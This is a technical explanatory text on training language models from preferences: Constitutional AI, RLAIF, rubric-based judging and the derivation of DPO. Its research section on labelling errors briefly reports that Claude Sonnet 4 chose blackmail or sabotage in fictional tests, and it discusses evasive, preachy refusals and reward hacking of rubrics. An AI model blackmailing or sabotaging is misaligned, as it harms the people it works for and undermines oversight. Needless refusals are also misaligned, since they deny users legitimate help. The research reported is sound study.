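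At 52 billion parameters, the models trained with AI labels were significantly more harmless than both kinds of RLHF model, and they were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. When the labelling model reasoned before giving its label, the resulting policy was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. *Claude's Constitution*, an early public explanation of the method by Anthropic, says that it can be a "Pareto improvement" on RLHF, with gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

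The experiment is weaker evidence about who should supply labels than it appears, because the crowdworkers and the AI model were given different instructions for labelling. For the original training labels, Anthropic asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless response, which favoured answers such as "I can't answer that". In the final test, it told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, so they judged the RLHF model by a standard that had not been used to label its training data.

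In one of the published samples, the RLHF model was asked how to get rid of homeless people and replied that it would not respond. The model trained with AI labels objected to the wording and discussed housing and addiction treatment. Bai and colleagues judged the two models' samples similarly harmless, but found those from the model trained with AI labels far less evasive. Part of that model's lead in harmlessness scores may therefore reflect its being less evasive.

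The policies also had different starting points, since only the Constitutional AI policy had been through the revision stage. Better instructions for the human labellers, or the same supervised training for both policies, might have narrowed the gap. The experiment does show that a developer could train a competitive assistant without human harmlessness labels. Isolating the labeller's effect requires a test that holds the rest of the pipeline fixed, which Google researchers later attempted.

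### Errors that pass from labeller to policy

The main objection to AI labels is that the labeller's errors and biases pass through the reward model into the policy. Random errors do limited damage. If a labeller in the A, B, C example reversed 20% of its choices at random, C would beat A 73% of the time instead of 88%. The fitted reward gap would shrink from 2 to about 1, but C would still rank first. A consistent bias is more serious because it can change the ranking. If a bias towards reassuring tone added 1.5 to B's reward, B would score 2.5 and outrank C, which would score 2. Collecting more labels from the same labeller would make the estimates of these rewards more precise but would not remove the bias.

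Bai and colleagues saw behaviour that such a bias could have caused. Policies trained for too long scolded users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or over-reactive answers, and judged informally that this helped.

Human labels also carry consistent biases, as InstructGPT's hedging and Anthropic's evasive assistant suggest. But when one model supplies every label, there are no other labellers whose different biases might offset its own. The labelling model may also share blind spots with the policy if the two had similar pretraining.

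Later work at Anthropic offers some evidence that a model and its reward model can share a blind spot. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from choosing blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests by fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour in similar situations. When a judge model selected the transcripts, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. Selecting them by their scores from Anthropic's RLHF reward model worked even less well. The researchers believe that this reward model, like Claude itself, was "not well calibrated on what appropriate behavior looks like" in such cases. They do not trace the fault to AI labels, so it could equally have come from human ones.

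Anthropic answers the objection by arguing that written principles are easier to inspect than a large set of labels. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and Bai and colleagues argue that nobody can feasibly summarise their combined effect. A person can read sixteen principles in a few minutes. OpenAI's human labellers also had written instructions, but when a model does the labelling, a developer can change a principle, relabel the same pairs and see which choices change. Doing this with people would mean paying them to label the pairs again.

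The argument is convincing about the instructions themselves, but reading a principle does not reveal how a model will apply it. The labeller's idea of a "wise" person comes from its pretraining data, and people can see that idea only in the labels it chooses. Its written reasoning is a limited guide, because inaccurate critiques often led to better revisions. The best check is still for people to examine a sample of the labels. Bai and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested.

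There is also evidence that a model can provide better training data than its own behaviour suggests. Kutasov and colleagues built a second dataset, in which an assistant advises users on ethical dilemmas. In the last step, Claude Sonnet 4 reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% without that step. This supports the revision stage of Constitutional AI more directly than the labelling stage, because the model rewrote answers rather than choosing between them.

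### Anthropic's use of AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

On its Transparency Hub, which summarises how it trains and tests each model, Anthropic (2026) names these sources of feedback:

| Models | Release | Feedback named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Human feedback and Constitutional AI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | September to November 2025 | Human and AI feedback |
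| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Human and AI feedback |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | AI feedback |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | April and May 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | September and October 2026 | None |

For the models in the last two rows, Anthropic says only that post-training aims for behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 names both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and says that crowd workers help with "preference selection". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview no longer names either method but repeats the sentence about crowd workers. None of these descriptions gives the proportion of AI labels or names the optimiser.

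In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution, a list of standalone principles, with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the document to create training data, including example conversations, texts about the constitution and "rankings of possible responses". The method therefore still includes preference labels from a model.

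The change complicates the argument from inspection, because a document that relies on judgement leaves more for the labeller to interpret. Anthropic grants that specific rules can make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but says that models apply them badly in unforeseen situations. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues still listed keeping rewards consistent with the constitution as a problem their methods do not solve.

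## Google's comparison of human and AI labels

Constitutional AI changed the labelling instructions and the starting policy along with the labeller, so its results could not isolate the effect of AI labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) kept nearly everything except the labeller the same. They trained pairs of policies from the same starting model with the same optimiser. In each pair, one policy's reward model learned from human labels and the other's from a language model's labels on the same pairs of responses.

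All the policies and reward models came from PaLM 2 XS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the much larger PaLM 2 L produced the AI labels. The human labels for summaries of Reddit posts were OpenAI's 92,000 existing comparisons. The human labels for helpful and harmless dialogue came from two Anthropic datasets with over 40,000 comparisons each.

The human and AI setups still differed slightly. The AI labels were probabilities, while the human labels were single choices. For summaries, the two reward models started from different PaLM 2 XS checkpoints, because each was about a percentage point more accurate when trained from its own checkpoint than from the other's.

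The optimiser was REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, so RLAIF does not imply PPO. It minimises

loss = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t) × (r(x, y) − V_t)

The term in brackets is the advantage, and it matches generalised advantage estimation with λ = 1 when the reward comes only at the end. REINFORCE doesn't use a probability ratio or clipping, but the researchers kept a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model, with β = 0.05, so training still used all four models.

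### How the labeller chooses

The prompt for a summary label starts with instructions, which in the detailed version define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The post and the two candidate summaries follow. The labeller writes a short explanation of which summary is better. The software adds this explanation to the prompt, followed by the words "Preferred Summary=", and reads the labeller's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token. It rescales them to add up to 1, which gives a soft label like those in Constitutional AI.

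The order of the candidates can affect the labeller's choice, an effect called position bias. To cancel it out, Lee and colleagues queried the labeller twice, swapping the candidates the second time, and averaged the results. For example, if the labeller gives response C a probability of 0.9 when C comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the average is 0.7.

Averaging can't recover a judgement that the labeller never made, though. If C gets 0.8 in first place and 0.3 in second, the labeller has picked the first slot both times. The average of 0.55 corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.20, so the pair teaches the reward model very little. With small labellers, this happened often:

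| Labeller | Agreement with human labels | Same slot chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

When PaLM 2 XS chose the same slot twice, it chose the second slot 99% of the time, which shows a bias towards that slot. PaLM 2 L chose the first slot in 94% of such cases. The 56% alone doesn't prove bias, because a labeller that tossed a coin would choose the same slot twice about half the time.

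Findings on position bias in newer judge models differ, partly because researchers measure it in different ways. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) uses the same-slot measure and reports rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half, so inconsistent choices in opposite directions cancel out. Across 21 judges, that gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language models it tested as judges. Querying in both orders is still a worthwhile precaution, especially with a small labeller.

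The other prompting techniques Lee and colleagues tried had mixed effects. Having the model write an explanation first raised agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 78.0% with the detailed instructions. Adding eight worked examples lowered it to 69.8%. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the labels lowered it to between 72.8% and 76.2%.

The AI labeller's best agreement with human annotators was 78%, compared with 73–77% between people on the same dataset. This comparison favours the AI labeller because the researchers measured its agreement only on summary pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident.

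### Results with human and AI labels

Human raters ranked responses from the different policies . 

Three raters assessed each set. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy, before and after a correction for length:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
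| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the differences between human and AI labels in the uncorrected columns was statistically significant. This makes a large difference unlikely on these two tasks, but a small one could have gone undetected because the whole project used only about 2,000 sets of responses.

Summaries averaged 164 characters with AI labels (RLAIF), 161 with human labels (RLHF) and 132 after SFT alone. To correct for length, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then calculated the win rate at a ratio of 1. For summaries, this removed more than half of the lead that RLAIF and RLHF each had over SFT. It barely changed the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF, because their summaries were similar in length.

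For harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately. They rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the model with SFT alone. This is the only task on which AI labels did significantly better. The human labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, while Google wrote the AI labeller's instructions, so the instructions may account for part of the gap. Raters also didn't score helpfulness in this test, so a model that refused every request could score 100%.

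The reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, at 74.2% against 79.3% on summaries and 67.8% against 76.0% on helpfulness. The policies trained with the two kinds of reward model still tied. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues compared two labelling prompts for summaries. The simpler prompt produced the more accurate reward model, at 77.9% against 74.2%, but raters preferred the other prompt's policy 59% of the time. A reward model's accuracy on human labels therefore does not reliably predict how good the resulting policy will be.

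The AI labeller doesn't have to be a large model like PaLM 2 L. When the researchers used PaLM 2 XS to label summaries instead, the policy still beat SFT 68% of the time, or 59% at equal length. The gains therefore don't depend on transferring knowledge from a larger model to a smaller one. Combining human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone.

AI labels were much cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated $0.06 per label at GPT-4's 2023 prices, including the explanation and the second query, against $0.67 for a human label from Google's annotation service. At those rates, labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $5,500 with a model and $62,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the labelling model. The gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, and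 an AI label less than one cent. He recommends starting with AI labels but expects larger projects to add human ones, because AI labels have less random noise but more consistent bias.

### Direct RLAIF

As the policy drifts away from the responses the reward model was trained on, the reward model becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale". In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose training leads the policy to a new response, D, which the SFT model almost never wrote. No label covers D, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Retraining the reward model at intervals is one solution, but it takes time.

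Direct RLAIF removes the reward model. During reinforcement learning, a judge model reads each new response and rates it from 1 to 10. The software reads the probability of each rating and calculates the expected score:

s(x, y) = Σ i × P(i | x, y), summed over i from 1 to 10

If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, the expected score is 7.7. The most likely rating is 7, the same as for many slightly worse responses, so the expected score distinguishes responses more finely. The software rescales this score to lie between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

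This method uses no preference pairs, so it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. It returns to the kind of rating that Ziegler and colleagues abandoned because people used the scale differently and their scores drifted. A single frozen judge with a fixed prompt avoids both problems, although its ratings can still be biased.

With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, direct RLAIF beat SFT on summaries 74% of the time. It beat the policy trained with a reward model, using labels from a same-size labeller, 60% of the time. At equal length, these figures fall to 65% and 56%. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF did better because it uses the judge's scores without a reward model in between, and because the reward can't become outdated as the policy changes. Avoiding position bias may also have helped. PaLM 2 XS chose by position in more than half of its comparisons, which a judge that sees one response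 at a time can't do. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Direct RLAIF beat SFT on helpfulness 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. A model can apparently recognise better answers than it usually writes, which leaves room for training to improve its answers.

The number of models in memory doesn't fall. The table applies the earlier memory rule, with every model at 7 billion parameters:

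| Model | RLAIF with a reward model | Direct RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Value model | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Reference model | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 14 GB | None |
| Judge model | Finished before this stage | 14 GB |
| Total | 252 GB | 252 GB |

If the judge is also the starting policy, as it was for helpfulness, one frozen copy could serve as both judge and reference model, reducing the total to 238 GB. A larger judge with 70 billion parameters would need 140 GB, unless the developer rented access to it on another company's servers.

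The main reduction in work comes before reinforcement learning, because there are no pairs to label and no reward model to train. But the judge has to score every response the policy generates. In ordinary RLAIF, the labeller labels the pairs only once, so using a very large one is practical.

### Written rubrics as rewards

If researchers ask a judge only for a score from 1 to 10, the standard depends mostly on the judge. By 2025, researchers were giving judges a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether using a rubric produces a better policy than using an unguided score.

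Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on questions about medicine and science. Stronger OpenAI models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually based on a reference answer. For a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, an essential criterion is that the response names ethanol, and an optional one is that it gives additional examples.

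The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight:

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With two essential criteria, one important and one optional, a response that meets only the essential ones scores 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67. In the second approach, which worked better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10.

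For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, GPT-4o mini scored them, and GRPO updated the policy. GRPO has no value model and GPT-4o mini ran on OpenAI's servers, so the researchers only had to train the policy.

In one experiment, they trained on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Guidance given to the judge | HealthBench score |
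|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The unguided judge in the first row is close to direct RLAIF. Giving the judge only a reference answer closed about two thirds of the gap between the unguided judge and the best rubric, so much of the gain came from better information rather than from the rubric format. HealthBench also favours policies trained on rubrics, because it grades responses with rubrics, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice science test, so these problems affect it less. On that test, the rubric method improved on the unguided judge by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

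The choice of judge affects the results even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with five different judges. HealthBench scores rose from 25.7% before training to between 29.6% and 33.9%, depending on the judge. Training with some judges also led to very long answers. With GPT-OSS-120b as the judge, 97% of responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average response length by more than half without lowering the score.

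Liu and colleagues got their best result, 36.4%, by combining two judges. They calculated each judge's expected rating from its probabilities, as in direct RLAIF, and gave more weight to the more confident judge. They also excluded responses on which the two judges strongly disagreed. Simply averaging two judges' ratings did no better than the best single judge.

Rubrics can become outdated in much the same way as reward models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger judge reduced undeserved credit but could not make up for faults missing from the rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) proposes training a rubric-writing model alongside the policy, so that the criteria keep up with changes in the policy's responses. This adds back a model that the developer has to train.

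Large developers now use judge models in this way too. Lambert (2026) said in a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, that modern reinforcement learning relies heavily on them for tasks without a checkable answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes replacing conventional reward models with rubric-guided judging for such tasks. The policy itself acts as the judge, so it needs no separate reward model or judge, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek reports needing only a small, varied set of human annotations.

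## DPO: training the policy directly on preference pairs

Rafailov and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in May 2023. DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, with almost the same classification loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model. It needs no separate reward model and no new responses from the policy during training, whereas methods that replace the reward model with judge models or rubrics still need those responses. They derived DPO from the same objective that PPO maximises, which is reward minus a KL penalty.

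### The best policy for a given reward

PPO approaches the best policy through many small updates. On average, they would stop once every response had the same penalised reward, because no response would then have an advantage. The condition

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = the same value for every y

is enough to determine the policy. Solving it gives probabilities proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

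A short proof shows that no other policy does better. For a single prompt, dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

minimise E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Since r(x, y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x, y)/β), both terms fit into one logarithm:

minimise E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The inner denominator is positive for every response that the reference model can produce, but its values don't add up to 1. Their sum is the partition function:

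Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the problem becomes

minimise KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to work that predates DPO.

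In the A, B, C example with β = 1, Z is 0.500 + 0.815 + 1.478 = 2.793:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

Under this policy, all three penalised rewards equal log Z = 1.027, which is also the highest value the objective can reach. Swapping the probabilities of A and C gave 1.025, which was already close to this maximum. The optimum depends strongly on β. With β = 0.1, C's optimal probability is above 99.99%. With β = 5, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.429, 0.315 and 0.256.

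With three responses, a developer could stop here and use π* directly. For a language model, Z(x) has far too many terms to compute.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

DPO avoids calculating Z(x) by using the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

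P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

This is the same property that stops comparisons from fixing the zero point of a reward.

The formula now gives the probability of each label in terms of the optimal policy and the reference model. The last step is to replace π* with the policy in training and look for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely. This means minimising

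loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred|x) / π_ref(preferred|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)))

averaged over the preference pairs. It is the reward model's loss with the network's score replaced by the implicit reward, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Both responses are fixed text, so gradients pass through their probabilities as they do in SFT.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, every implicit reward is 0, and the loss on a pair in which C beat A is 0.693. At the optimum, C's implicit reward is log(0.529 / 0.2) = 0.973 and A's is log(0.179 / 0.5) = −1.027. They differ by 2, as the true rewards do, and the loss on that pair is 0.127, the same as for a reward model with the right gap.

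Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward this way loses no information that could be learned from comparisons. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function gives an equivalent one in the required form. In the example, this turns the rewards 0, 1 and 2 into the implicit rewards −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. The proof requires the reference model to give every response a probability above zero.

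The loss doesn't depend on who supplied the labels, so DPO works equally well with human and AI preferences. It can also use soft labels like those in Constitutional AI, with Δ as the difference in implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of several responses, though Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers use it far less.

### What the gradient does

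For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

−β × σ(r̂(x, rejected) − r̂(x, preferred)) × [∇ log π(preferred|x) − ∇ log π(rejected|x)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. A training step moves against this gradient. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, using the same ∇ log π that SFT computes for an example response.

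The σ factor weights each pair by how poorly the implicit rewards fit its label. It starts at 0.5, falls to 0.119 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the other's, and rises to 0.881 when it is 2 lower, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence.

The weight also explains why training settles at the optimum when labels are noisy. With the true reward gap of 2, C wins 88.1% of its comparisons with A. At the optimum, each of those labels has a weight of 0.119. The other 11.9% of labels favour A, and each has a weight of 0.881. Multiplying each group's share of the labels by its weight gives 0.105 in both cases, so their opposing gradients cancel.

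Rafailov and colleagues tested a loss without this weight, called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On Reddit summaries, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so lowering a rejected response's log-probability further always reduces the unweighted loss.

Other researchers were working on similar losses at the time. SLiC-HF, which came out slightly before DPO, trains the policy until the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a fixed margin. SLiC-HF also adds an SFT term to the loss to keep the policy from drifting, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. RRHF, another method from 2023, also avoids reinforcement learning but still needs a reward model to rank the responses.

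DPO's update resembles a policy gradient, since both multiply ∇ log π by a number. In REINFORCE, that number is the advantage of a response the policy has just generated. DPO takes its responses from the dataset and computes the number from four log-probabilities, one from the policy and one from the reference model for each of the two responses. It needs no sampling, advantage estimate or value model. A baseline would be the same for both responses to a prompt, so it would cancel, as Z(x) does.

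The "wrong order" refers to the implicit rewards, which measure change relative to the reference model. A policy can therefore lower its loss while still giving the worse response a higher probability than the better one. If training lowers A's probability from 0.5 to 0.45 and raises C's from 0.2 to 0.25, the loss on "C beats A" falls from 0.693 to 0.542, but the policy still produces A almost twice as often as C. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, defines accuracy during training as the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, so this pair counts as correct.

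Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this shows the derivation implicitly assumes that the optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability. The algebra doesn't need that assumption. With β = 5, the optimal policy gives A 0.429 and C 0.256, yet the implicit rewards still differ by 2, and exact reinforcement learning would arrive at the same policy. They rightly warn, though, that if the reference model strongly favours bad responses and β is large, neither a low DPO loss nor a high accuracy shows that the policy will usually choose the better response.

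### What the derivation assumes

Both DPO's derivation and the usual way of training a reward model assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the labels had no noise and people always preferred C to A, no finite gap in reward would fit their choices, and DPO's loss would keep falling as the policy moved further from the reference model. RLHF's reward model has the same problem, but the second stage of RLHF then balances the fitted reward against a separate KL penalty.

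The derivation also assumes the policy can represent π*. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the proof lets the policy assign any probability to any response. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing one probability changes others. When no setting of the parameters gives the true reward, DPO finds the closest implicit reward the network can express, and which reward counts as closest depends partly on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

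The example has three responses, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities it gives the responses are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, in the same order. Raising the probability of the middling response therefore lowers that of the best one. If nearly all the pairs compare the middling response with the worst, DPO increases θ, because people prefer the middling one. With β = 5, the probability of the middling response rises to 40%, that of the best falls to 27%, and the average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.94. This would happen even with unlimited data whose noise followed the Bradley-Terry model. RLHF would do better, because a separate reward model could learn from the few other pairs that the best response is best, and reinforcement learning would then reduce θ. A one-parameter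 policy is an extreme case, so the example shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are in large networks.

The remaining assumption is coverage, meaning that the data include the responses that matter. Suppose the reference model gives a fourth response, D, a probability of one in a million, and D appears in no preference pair. A policy could give D a probability of 0.9 and divide the other 0.1 among A, B and C in the optimal proportions. The differences in implicit reward between A, B and C would be the same as under the optimal policy, so the DPO loss would be too. But the policy would answer D nine times out of ten, and C's probability would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.053 even though people preferred it.

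Reinforcement learning would correct this, because a policy that often produces D also samples it often. With β = 1, the KL penalty would subtract log(0.9 / 0.000001) = 13.7 from D's reward each time. DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty, but DPO doesn't sample from the current policy during training, so it never measures the divergence.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this difference into a theorem. DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only under global coverage, which requires a constant C such that

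π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every response y and every possible policy π

A policy could put all its probability on one response, so the reference model has to give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Online reinforcement learning needs the bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the theorem to explain why PPO has done better than DPO when the preference data lack variety.

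No language model meets the global condition in a useful way, because there are more than 10^112 possible continuations of only 24 tokens, and at least one must have a probability below 10^−112. The theorem therefore describes what can go wrong in the worst case. Song and colleagues argue that DPO works in practice because networks generalise, so training on some responses also changes the probabilities of similar ones in a helpful direction.

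Developers can choose a reference model that fits the data. Rafailov and colleagues recommend the model that generated the pairs. If that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference.

### The models that remain

DPO trains one model and keeps one frozen. By the earlier memory rule, with 7 billion parameters each, the totals are:

| Model | RLHF with PPO | DPO | DPO with stored reference probabilities |
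|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 112 GB | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Value model | 112 GB | None | None |
| Reward model | 14 GB | None | None |
| Reference model | 14 GB | 14 GB | Finished before training |
| Total | 252 GB | 126 GB | 112 GB |

The setup in the last column is possible because the preference pairs don't change during training. The reference model can process the whole dataset once beforehand, after which the developer only needs to store two numbers per pair. PPO cannot do this because the policy generates new responses during training. Hugging Face offers this precomputation as an option for DPO, and otherwise uses the policy's initial state as the reference model.

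Lambert says using stored probabilities cuts peak memory by 50%. That is correct if one counts only the weights of two equally large models. If one also counts the policy's gradients and optimiser state, the saving is 14 GB out of 126 GB, or 11%.

DPO also saves the 112 GB needed to train a reward model beforehand and avoids the slow text generation that takes up most of PPO's training time. Lambert thinks DPO's greatest effect was to let many more people experiment with preference training.

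DPO still needs tuning. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summaries, with batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. According to Lambert, other developers took some months to find that it works best with surprisingly low learning rates.

### The reward model inside the policy

The DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". DPO removes the separate reward network, but after training, anyone with the policy and the reference model can still score a response by calculating its implicit reward. Lambert describes DPO as learning a reward model "at its core", and thinks people often misunderstand this point.

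This raises the question of whether the policy is as good a reward model as a dedicated one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same loss. The only difference was whether the reward came from an added output layer or from the log-probability ratio. The table shows how often each kind ranked unseen pairs correctly after training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset:

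| Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did worse on ordinary chat but better on mathematics and code. A smaller experiment suggests why it did worse on chat. The researchers trained models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. Separate reward models ranked all the paraphrases correctly, while implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Raising a sentence's probability raises the probability of its particular tokens, which can make a paraphrase less likely. A separate reward model scores an internal representation of the text, which is often similar for sentences with similar meanings.

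Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained a model to tell valid from invalid round trips through a network of points, a problem where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Its implicit rewards ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, but the model could not generate any valid trips. Implicit rewards depend on how a response's probability has changed, so they can be accurate even when the probability of every correct response is still tiny.

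### In what sense DPO is reinforcement learning

DPO uses reinforcement learning's objective without its training loop. The derivation treats the whole response as a single action, and for that simple case the optimal policy has an exact formula. Training then fits this formula to preference labels. Agents in games normally need trial and error because they don't know the effects of their actions, whereas in text generation the effect is known, since each chosen token is simply added to the text.

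*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) derives the same loss with each token as a separate action. It shows that a language model's output scores can be read as Q-values, which in reinforcement learning are the total future reward expected after an action. At the optimum, β times the log ratio for a single token equals that token's advantage. DPO can therefore assign credit to individual tokens, although every label applies to a whole response.

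In the version of the example where A and C are two tokens long and share their first token, that token has a probability of 0.700 under the reference model and 0.708 under the optimal policy, a log ratio of 0.01. The probability of C's second token rises from 0.286 to 0.747, a log ratio of 0.96. The two log ratios add up to C's implicit reward of 0.97. Like PPO with an accurate value model, DPO gives nearly all the credit to the token that distinguishes C from A. It needs no value model to do this because the shared token contributes equally to both sides of the pair and cancels.

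### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, they trained GPT-2 (774 million parameters) to continue the opening words of film reviews with positive sentiment. The SFT model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening. A sentiment classifier, rather than people, labelled the pairs and supplied the true reward.

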